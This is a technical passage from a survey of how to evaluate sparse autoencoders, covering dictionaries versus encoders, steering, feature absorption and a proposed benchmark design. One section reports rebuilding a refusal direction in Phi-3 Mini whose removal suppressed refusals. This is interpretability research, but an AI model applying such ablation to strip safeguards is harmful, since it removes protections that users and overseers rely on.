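### Finding the part to repair

The most practical reason for separate scores is that they can show a team what to work on. If a solver fixes most of an SAE's errors without changing its atoms, the encoder needs improvement. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, report a case where this diagnosis led to the right fix. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with several random seeds and checked whether different runs produced the same codes. After matching the atoms of two runs, they measured code overlap, the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

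Nelson and colleagues used a TopK variant that allows negative coefficients, because their data contained them. The atoms of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but the code overlap was only 0.49. With orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) on the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91, so the encoder was the weaker part. They then trained SAEs with an encoder that takes five steps modelled on LISTA. The overlap reached almost 1, and the squared error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. These SAEs also had a penalty on overlapping atoms, but that penalty had made almost no difference on its own.

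Scoring the dictionary separately also allows fairer comparisons with methods that have no trained encoder, such as ITDA and DB-KSVD, because the same solver can compute the codes for every dictionary.

### Latents that detect but do not steer

Monitoring also relies on a latent's firings, while steering relies on its atom. Many latents can detect a concept or steer towards it, but not both, so one score can't cover both uses.

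In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both abilities for 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they multiplied its atom by the model's output matrix and listed the 20 output tokens with the highest resulting values. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much a strong intervention on the latent raises the probability of the listed tokens after a neutral prompt.

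Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while latents in late layers showed the reverse. Few had high scores on both. For example, one latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent text about hair.

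The "primary" atom may correctly represent that the current word is "primary", in which case "school" is a sensible prediction. Poor steering is therefore weak evidence of a bad dictionary, but the example shows that a good detection score cannot substitute for a steering score.

Dropping latents with an output score below 0.1 improved steering on AxBench, raising the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the lower scores AxBench originally reported for SAEs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research, similarly found that many of the latents agents chose separated a concept well by activation, but few steered reliably. The latents that four of the models chose for Portuguese had no relevant effect on any of six prompts.

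### Reading a steering vector without the encoder

For some tasks, researchers need the dictionary's atoms but cannot rely on the encoder. A steering vector is often the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, and researchers want to know which features it contains. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried to find the features in a Gemma-2-2B steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

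When the encoder was applied to the steering vector, its two strongest latents had coefficients of 95.0 and 36.3. Mayne and colleagues then encoded a vector of zeros, and the same latents had coefficients of 89.1 and 35.9, so nearly all of both original values came from the encoder's biases. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the first latent's direction, whatever the prompt, and a bias of about 86 cancels it. The steering vector lacks this component because it is the difference between two average activations, but the encoder still adds the bias. Scaling up the steering vector does not restore the missing component.

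A second problem is that a difference between activations can contain negative amounts of a feature. About half of the latents that fired on the prompts were stronger on the side being subtracted, but the encoder cannot give them negative coefficients. Some of this negative signal appeared as positive activity in other latents pointing in nearly the opposite direction. A solver avoids the bias problem, but it fixes this one only if it allows negative coefficients. Even then, a negative amount of one atom and a positive amount of its near-opposite may fit the difference almost equally well.

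Solvers have had some success at this task. The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used gradient pursuit to rebuild a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, from two atoms. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original. FISTA found the same two atoms. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting their average codes also found them. This method gives the encoder the kind of input it was trained on.

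Agreement between three methods suggests that these atoms were not an artefact of one solver. But the test used only 100 samples and one safety classifier, and the results got worse when the reconstruction used more or fewer atoms. For sycophancy, the rebuilt vector was less effective than the original on Phi-3, and no sparse combination reproduced the effect on Gemma models.

### Parts that learn together

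One objection to swapping is that training adapts the atoms and the encoder to each other, so a new solver creates a pairing nobody would use. Nelson and colleagues' results on a real model, Pythia-160M, give this objection some support. The table compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

| SAE | Squared error | Similarity of atoms | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, OMP |
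|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| TopK with negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlapping atoms | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| The same, with the penalty and a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

OMP produced more consistent codes than the ordinary encoder on synthetic data, but less consistent codes on Pythia in every row. Also on Pythia, the five-step encoder made both atoms and codes less consistent, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. One likely reason for OMP's result on Pythia is that it selects atoms one after another, so a small difference between two dictionaries can change the first choice and every choice after it.

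However, a consistent encoder can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake in every run. The table shows that a solver is not automatically better than an encoder, but not that the encoder's codes are closer to the truth. The solver's result is still evidence of what the atoms can do, and work on steering vectors shows that some people do use a solver with them.

When a dictionary and its inference are trained together, finding a fault in the atoms does not show that the atoms caused it. Vafaii and colleagues found that worse inference during training can produce worse atoms. Swapping one part after training shows which part has the fault now, but finding the cause requires changing one part and training again.

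### Does an atom keep its meaning under another solver?

A deeper objection is that a latent gets its meaning from the inputs on which it fires. If a solver uses the same atom on different inputs, the atom may no longer represent the same feature.

Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when two SAEs have identical dictionaries. A two-dimensional version of their construction has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the activation exactly. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second, so an atom that seems meaningful in one SAE might never fire in the other. Identifying a dictionary, meaning learning the same atoms every time, is therefore not enough to identify the codes.

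They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign, if three conditions hold: both SAEs reconstruct every input with little error, the atoms active on any two typical inputs overlap little, and the combinations of active atoms vary enough. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. So if one dictionary meets these conditions with two inference methods, the methods must find nearly the same features in each input.

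The theorem is useful only for errors much smaller than those of real SAEs. On Pythia, the squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations of length one. But the penalty on overlapping atoms had the effect the theory suggests. This penalty adds up each active atom's squared cosine similarities with the other active atoms, then averages the sums. In the table, it made the codes from OMP more reproducible, raising their overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, but made the dictionary slightly less reproducible, as measured by the similarity of the atoms. This is further evidence that the reproducibility of the dictionary and that of the codes are separate properties.

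Firing patterns are not enough to establish what a latent means either. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a latent's effect across the contexts that activate it, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) concludes that a direction's influence on the output depends on context. So an atom's effect on the model is a separate question from when an encoder uses it.

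The objection still rules out the common shortcut of reusing a latent's description with a solver when the description came from reading the texts on which the encoder fired. That description depends on both the atom and the encoder, so anyone who switches to a solver has to check it again. The objection doesn't apply to comparing atoms with known directions, or to testing what happens when a researcher adds an atom to the model's activations.

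### Solver settings and everyday use

Another objection is that a dictionary's reconstruction score always depends on the solver and the sparsity level. In the refusal experiment, three atoms gave the closest reconstruction but four worked best overall, so researchers should report the solver and sparsity level with the result. Dictionary MCC avoids the problem because it needs no solver.

Most people use the dictionary and encoder as a pair. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a typical steering method, in which a developer compares latent activations on positive and negative examples, picks the latent that best separates them, and adds its atom to the model's activations. The choice of latent depends on the encoder and the effect depends on the atom, so the method can fail if either is bad. This is a good reason to keep a joint score for the complete task, but separate scores are also useful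 because a developer whose steering fails will want to know whether to choose another latent or train another dictionary.

### Feature absorption

The hardest case for separate scoring is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by testing whether latents could identify the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

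Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main latent was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent's atom before setting the latent to zero, the effect was no longer significant, so the model was using the part of the atom that carried the first letter.

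To see why this is hard to score, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short", where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors. The word "short" gives the activation s + t. In full absorption, the atoms are s and (s + t)/√2. The encoder activates the first only when t is absent, and gives the second a coefficient of 1.41 on "short". Each cell of the table shows the two coefficients and the squared error on that word for one combination of atoms and type of inference.

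| Inference | Absorbed atoms | True atoms, s and t |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's encoder | 0 and 1.41; error 0 | 0 and 1.41; error 1.17 |
| Perfect detectors for s and t | 1 and 1; error 0.59 | 1 and 1; error 0 |
| Matching pursuit, up to two atoms | 0 and 1.41; error 0 | 1 and 1; error 0 |

Matching pursuit does not help with the absorbed atoms, since it returns the same code as the encoder. The SAE has no amortisation gap on this word, but a monitor that relied on the first latent would still miss the S. Using the true atoms with the old encoder does not help either. Perfect detectors would fix the monitor but make the reconstruction worse unless the atoms changed too, because the errors in the encoder and the dictionary compensate for each other.

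Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent often still fired alongside the specific feature, but with a coefficient of about 0.2 instead of 1. Firing F1 would count this as a success, but a monitor with a threshold above that coefficient would miss the general feature.

A missed firing does not always indicate absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of the words for a letter. No other latent had absorbed the missing words, because these SAEs had no latent that represented the letter. Firings alone do not distinguish absorption from a missing latent, so researchers also have to check whether the atoms of other active latents contain the missing direction.

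### When the objective prefers the wrong features

The objective that trains the dictionary and the inference may also cause absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a specific feature that occurs only with a general one. Let s be the direction of the general feature, t the direction of the specific one, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder row for the general latent is s − δt, and the atom for the specific latent points along t + δs. On "short", the general latent fires with strength 1 − δ, and the specific atom supplies the missing δs. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ.

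The penalty does change. If the atoms have length one, the coefficients for "short" add up to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This sum falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The paper's proof does not fix the length of the atoms, so its sum is 2 − δ, but the conclusion is the same. Since the error stays at zero, training favors more absorption even if it starts with the correct features.

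A perfect encoder would not change this. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies the best solutions of the L1 objective when each code is free to take its best value, so there is no amortisation gap. One necessary condition relates the angle between two atoms to when their features occur. It uses the strength of the second feature, minus its average and rescaled so that "off" equals −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between the atoms must lie within the range of this quantity while the first feature is off.

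Suppose the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range is the single value −1. The cosine similarity must therefore be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. The objective thus rules out separate atoms for a general feature and a specific one that implies it. Absorption avoids this problem by turning the general feature into "dog, but not labrador", which is off when "labrador" is on.

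Dorrell also tested the condition on about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None violated it on text like the training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Language surely contains concepts that imply other concepts, so the lack of such pairs on familiar text probably reflects the objective more than the model. The theory covers only the L1 objective, and passing the test does not prove that a solution is optimal.

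Limiting the number of active atoms does not avoid the problem. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study a simplified model in which features are perpendicular and either on or off. Consider a case with three features but only two atoms, both of which may be active. Replacing an atom for one feature with an atom that combines it with a second feature lowers the error if the second is present in more than half of the inputs that contain the first. They conclude that purer features then require either more active atoms or a worse reconstruction. Their proofs rely on strong assumptions, so they help explain why real SAEs are pushed toward atoms that combine features, but they don't predict how strongly.

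If the objective is at fault, changing it should improve the features. The spatial SAEs of Mencattini and colleagues, whose training objective rewards agreement between neighbouring image patches, provide some evidence for this. These SAEs also have a different encoder, so the most useful comparison is with the same network trained without the spatial terms. On synthetic data, adding the terms improved the F1 for detecting the true concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points. In every matched run against ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the full method recovered the concepts better but reconstructed the data worse. With JumpReLU it nearly always did better on both, so better features don't always require less accurate reconstruction.

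On synthetic data, researchers can test the objective by comparing the training loss of the true atoms and codes with that of the learned ones. If the learned solution has the lower loss, as in the "short" example, better optimisation would not lead to the true features. If the true solution has the lower loss, the encoder or the training is at fault.

Because of absorption, we can't divide all of an SAE's errors between its dictionary and its inference. Measuring the two separately is still useful because it exposes this problem: the atoms differ from the true directions, the solver agrees with the encoder, and the general latent still misses its feature. The arguments from joint training and meaning also limit what we can learn from separate judgments, since a swap can't show what originally caused a fault, and a latent's description may not hold under a different solver. The remaining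 objections only require researchers to name the solver and its settings and keep a joint score for the way people will use the SAE.

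## What would a benchmark that scores the two separately look like?

A benchmark could meet these requirements with a grid in which each row is a dictionary, each column is a way of computing codes, and each cell holds the pair's score. The first column uses each SAE's own encoder, which gives the usual joint score, and each other column applies one solver to every dictionary. No published benchmark appears to have all the parts described here, so the design combines published proposals with inferences from earlier experiments.

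### The grid

The central idea, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, is to compare dictionaries by running the same solver on all of them at a range of L0s. Barin-Pacela and colleagues came closest to a full grid of dictionaries and inference methods when they compared an SAE's encoder, FISTA on the SAE's atoms, and FISTA on the true atoms.

Using two solvers would be better than using one, because gradient pursuit and FISTA search in different ways and tend to make different errors. If two dictionaries rank the same way with both, the ranking is less likely to depend on the solver. FISTA also makes the comparison fairer when the grid includes MP-SAEs, whose atoms have already adapted to matching pursuit.

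Another column could use a new encoder, trained from scratch for each dictionary with the atoms held fixed. If the new encoder does much better than the original, the original was poorly trained. If both score equally far below the solvers, a one-pass encoder may be unable to do better. O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders this way on the true dictionary of a small synthetic problem.

All the cells in one comparison should have the same measured L0. Gradient pursuit can stop after k atoms, and FISTA's penalty can be adjusted on separate data until its average L0 is k. The simplest method for an SAE's own encoder is to keep the k largest coefficients, but this works only when the encoder activates at least k latents. The benchmark should therefore also report the encoder's score at its original L0.

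Several smaller choices can also change the result:

- **Scaling of the activations.** Vafaii and colleagues trained their models on whitened activations, which have the same variance in every direction, but left the Gemma Scope SAEs with their original preprocessing. Squared errors from the two are not comparable until the reconstructions are converted to the same scale.
- **Length of the atoms.** Matching pursuit assumes atoms of length one. With an atom of length 0.9, a step removes only 81 per cent of the component it should remove. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin found that atoms in the sparser MP-SAEs became shorter than one.
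- **Dead latents.** A solver can use an atom that the encoder never activates. The benchmark should report results with and without these atoms, since some may be little more than random directions.
- **Negative coefficients.** Most SAEs don't allow them, but ITDA and DB-KSVD do. Each solver needs a stated rule.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two SAEs get the following scores, where higher is better. All the numbers are invented.

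| Dictionary | Own encoder | Gradient pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.90 |

A is better with its own encoder, but B is better with the common solver. The average effects are:

dictionary effect (B minus A) = (0.76 + 0.90)/2 − (0.80 + 0.84)/2 = 0.01

inference effect (solver minus encoder) = (0.84 + 0.90)/2 − (0.80 + 0.76)/2 = 0.09

The interaction is how much the solver's advantage differs between the dictionaries:

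interaction = (0.90 − 0.76) − (0.84 − 0.80) = 0.10

A "dictionary quality" figure based on the average effect would put B ahead by 0.01, but nobody who uses these SAEs would see that difference. Choosing B loses 0.04 with the built-in encoders and gains 0.06 with gradient pursuit. When the interaction is this large, the benchmark should report each cell separately and leave out the average.

The interaction could mean that B's atoms suit only some kinds of inference, or that B's encoder is worse than A's, since the two SAEs have different encoders. Running a second solver on both dictionaries would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose FISTA scores 0.82 on A and 0.87 on B. B then leads by 0.06 with the first solver and 0.05 with FISTA, so the interaction between the solvers is only 0.01. It would be reasonable to conclude that B has better atoms for sparse solvers, by about 0.055,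 and a weak encoder. If A had instead scored higher with FISTA, there would be no general answer to which dictionary is better.

### Controls and noise

Each control should have a predictable result, so that a surprising score reveals a problem with the metric or the code.

Random atoms show how much a solver can achieve on each metric without a learned dictionary. The shuffled-decoder control is more useful in a grid because its expected effect differs between columns. Shuffling ruins the reconstruction from the SAE's own encoder, but a solver computes new codes from the shuffled atoms, so its score should not change.

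On synthetic data, the grid should include the true dictionary paired with every solver and with the true codes. If a trained SAE beats the true dictionary with the true codes, as happened with SCR, the metric is rewarding something other than the true features. A test set with new combinations of features, like the one Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, would show whether an encoder has adapted to familiar combinations. They note that no public benchmark does this with natural-language concepts, so for now it is only possible on synthetic data.

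Average effects and interactions have different minimum reliable differences. Chanin's threshold for comparing two single scores is 3.93 times the standard deviation between repeated evaluations. If the noise is independent and equally large in all four cells, the multiplier is 2.78 for the average dictionary effect and 5.55 for the interaction. Automated interpretability had a standard deviation of 0.004, so its thresholds are 0.011 and 0.022. In the invented example, the dictionary effect of 0.01 would be too small to detect reliably, but the interaction of 0.10 would be well above its threshold.

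These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. Anyone claiming that one training method is better than another also has to allow for differences between training runs, which can be much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with three seeds, and the single-latent probing scores had a standard deviation of 0.026. If two methods both varied that much, a comparison with three seeds each could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.06 or more. Using ten seeds each would lower this to about 0.024.

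### The protocol in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*

Korznikov and colleagues have published a short protocol for part of this work. Appendix J of their paper recommends four steps for anyone who claims that standard metrics show an SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the Frozen Decoder, Soft-Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder baselines alongside the new SAE, with identical data and settings. Each baseline should start from the kind of random vectors that the main experiments used for it.
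2. Evaluate the new SAE and all three baselines on the same metrics that support the claim.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

The protocol is practical because it needs no new metrics. Korznikov and colleagues report that training each SAE takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so a new SAE and its three baselines take about 48 hours per seed, or 144 hours for three seeds. They say substantially outperforming the baselines would be stronger evidence of real feature learning, but they do not define "substantially". Chanin's thresholds could provide a minimum.

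The protocol compares complete SAEs, so it does not separate the new SAE's dictionary from its inference. Adding the baselines' dictionaries to the grid would extend the protocol. If the Frozen Decoder scores well on a metric with its own encoder but badly with a solver, the good score came from the encoder. Running a solver on the Frozen Encoder's atoms would show how good a dictionary can become when the codes used to train it are nearly random.

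The table shows which parts of the design are published and which are inferences.

| Part of the design | Origin |
|---|---|
| One solver for every dictionary, at several L0s | Published by Google DeepMind |
| Encoder, solver and true dictionary compared on synthetic data | Published by Barin-Pacela and colleagues |
| Two solvers, with a check that they agree | Inference |
| A new encoder for each learned dictionary | Inference from O'Neill and colleagues' test with true atoms |
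| Random atoms with a solver | Published by Google DeepMind |
| Shuffled decoder, and a perfect SAE on synthetic data | Published by Chanin |
| Frozen baselines with their own encoders | Published by Korznikov and colleagues |
| Frozen baselines' atoms with common solvers | Inference |
| Minimum reliable difference between two scores | Published by Chanin |
| Thresholds for average effects and interactions | Inference |

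### How credit for improvements would change

If a JumpReLU SAE beats a ReLU SAE, the gain could come from better atoms or from coefficients without shrinkage. If the lead disappears when both dictionaries use the same solver at the same L0, the gain would have come from the inference, and anyone who only needs directions for steering would have little reason to switch.

Matryoshka SAEs have a high dictionary MCC on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that they learn better atoms. The evidence would be stronger if they also led when every dictionary was paired with the same solvers. The grid would need to score features as well as reconstruction, because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matryoshka SAEs performed worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents. Pairing the dictionary with a solver might hide this fault, because the solver could use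 the dead latents' atoms.

The usual comparison of reconstruction is unfair because the MP-SAE gets a solver while the other SAEs get a one-pass encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* attributes MP-SAEs' ability to extract correlated features to their repeated search of the residual. Running matching pursuit on a BatchTopK dictionary would test how much of the reconstruction advantage comes from that search. If BatchTopK then matched the MP-SAE's reconstruction, the MP-SAE's training would not explain the original advantage.

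Vafaii and colleagues ran a partial comparison of this kind for BeFOND. At 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.789 on single-latent probing and 0.827 on RAVEL. Another model with repeated inference, which learned its atoms with the standard optimiser Adam, scored 0.751 and 0.685. Repeated inference alone therefore does not explain BeFOND's results, but the two models also compute their codes differently. Swapping their dictionaries would show whether BeFOND's advantage comes mainly from its atoms.

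Separate scores would make some improvements easy to attribute. A commenter on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reported that AI agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task with a method applied at inference time. If the method leaves the trained atoms unchanged, dictionary MCC stays the same and the whole gain comes from inference.

### What released SAEs would need to document

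Other researchers can add an SAE to the grid only if they know how to use its dictionary without its encoder. A release should include the offset, the lengths of the atoms, any scaling or whitening of the activations, and a list of dead latents. It should also give the training data, the number of tokens and the random seed.

The release also has to state how the encoder computes codes after training, since this can differ from the method used during training. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the SAELens software saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. They can then process inputs without needing a whole batch, but their L0 on new text may differ from the k used in training. For a solver, the release has to state the algorithm, the number of steps, the penalty and the stopping rule. One of Chanin's MP-SAEs could take up to 300 steps but had an L0 of only about 85, so you couldn't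 tell from L0 alone how much computation it used.

### Which metrics need a second version

Explained variance, loss recovered and sae-probes would each need a second version that uses codes from the common solvers. The original sae-probes score would still measure the encoder, while the new one would test whether the dictionary lets a solver isolate a concept. RAVEL would need a new mask for each solver, and automated interpretability would need new descriptions based on the solver's codes.

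A second absorption score, computed with a solver instead of the encoder, would help locate the cause of a missed feature. If the general latent fires correctly with the solver but not with the encoder, the encoder is the cause. If it fires correctly with neither, the cause may be the atoms or the sparsity objective.

The steering test needs a version that chooses atoms without using the encoder's output. For example, it could choose the atom most similar to the difference between the model's average activations on inputs with and without a concept. This would test whether the dictionary contains a useful direction, even if the SAE's own latent for the concept is hard to find.

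SCR and TPP do not seem worth extending, given how unreliable they are. Chanin also found them too slow to run on MP-SAEs, apparently because their implementations rely on fast encoding. Dictionary MCC needs no second version because it doesn't use codes.

### What the solvers would cost

A solver's compute goes mainly to multiplying by the whole dictionary at every step. Google DeepMind's version of gradient pursuit does this three times per step, so 100 steps take about as much compute as 300 encoder passes. FISTA needs two multiplications per iteration, or 200 for 100 iterations.

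Chanin's MP-SAEs give a rough conversion to time. Training one with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens, with up to 300 steps per input, took around 24 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE. The MP-SAE therefore processed about 12.5 million tokens an hour. That rate includes training, so solving alone should be faster.

SAEBench's sparse probing uses 175,000 texts in all, or 17.5 million tokens if the average text has 100 tokens. The table gives estimated times for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

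| Atoms | Multiplications per token, encoder | Gradient pursuit, 100 steps | FISTA, 100 iterations | Approximate H100 hours for 17.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 38 million | 11 billion | 8 billion | 0.7 |
| 65,536 | 151 million | 45 billion | 30 billion | 2.8 |
| 524,288 | 1.2 billion | 362 billion | 242 billion | 22 |

Probing would take up to about 130 GPU hours for eight dictionaries of 65,536 atoms, two solvers and three levels of L0. Based on Korznikov and colleagues' figure, training eight SAEs of similar size would take about 100 A100 hours, so a full evaluation could take more GPU time than the training. Measuring only reconstruction on a million tokens would take about 8 hours for the same grid. It would be sensible to measure reconstruction across the whole grid and run the slower metrics at fewer sparsity levels.

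Experiments on synthetic data take much less compute. An ordinary SAE for SynthSAEBench trains in 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, so training 175 of them (five designs, seven L0s and five seeds) would take roughly 44 to 58 hours. MP-SAEs would take longer.

The benchmark should publish the amount of computation each method uses beside its scores. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* reports the number of steps for each method and the median time per sample. It measures time on untrained models, which is reasonable when the number of steps is fixed. A solver that stops when the error is low enough would need to be timed on the trained dictionary, because better atoms could let it stop sooner. The benchmark should also include the computation used in training. BeFOND with 524,288 latents matched the Gemma Scope SAE's single-latent probing score after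 about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAE, but it does more computation per token.

### Limits

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the grid can show which dictionary works better with a given solver but not which one is correct. Nelson and colleagues note that SAE dictionaries may not meet the conditions for recovering codes uniquely, so a solver could select the wrong atoms even if every atom in the dictionary were right. Two solvers that agree could both be returning the same wrong code.

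Synthetic data provide the missing ground truth but may rank methods in the wrong order. TopK may be an example. It led in recovering synthetic features but not in the scores on Gemma, although those scores may have been unable to detect its lead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a real model has, or how correlated and hierarchical they are. They treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is weaker if the synthetic data are harder than real activations in another way, such as having more overlap between features. Synthetic results are therefore most useful for finding faults that researchers can then look for in language models.

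In a March 2025 post cited by Korznikov and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was "deprioritising SAE research" after negative results on downstream tasks. This makes a benchmark less useful for ranking many similar SAEs, but separate scores for the dictionary and the inference could still show whether poor inference contributed to such results and whether existing dictionaries are worth reusing.
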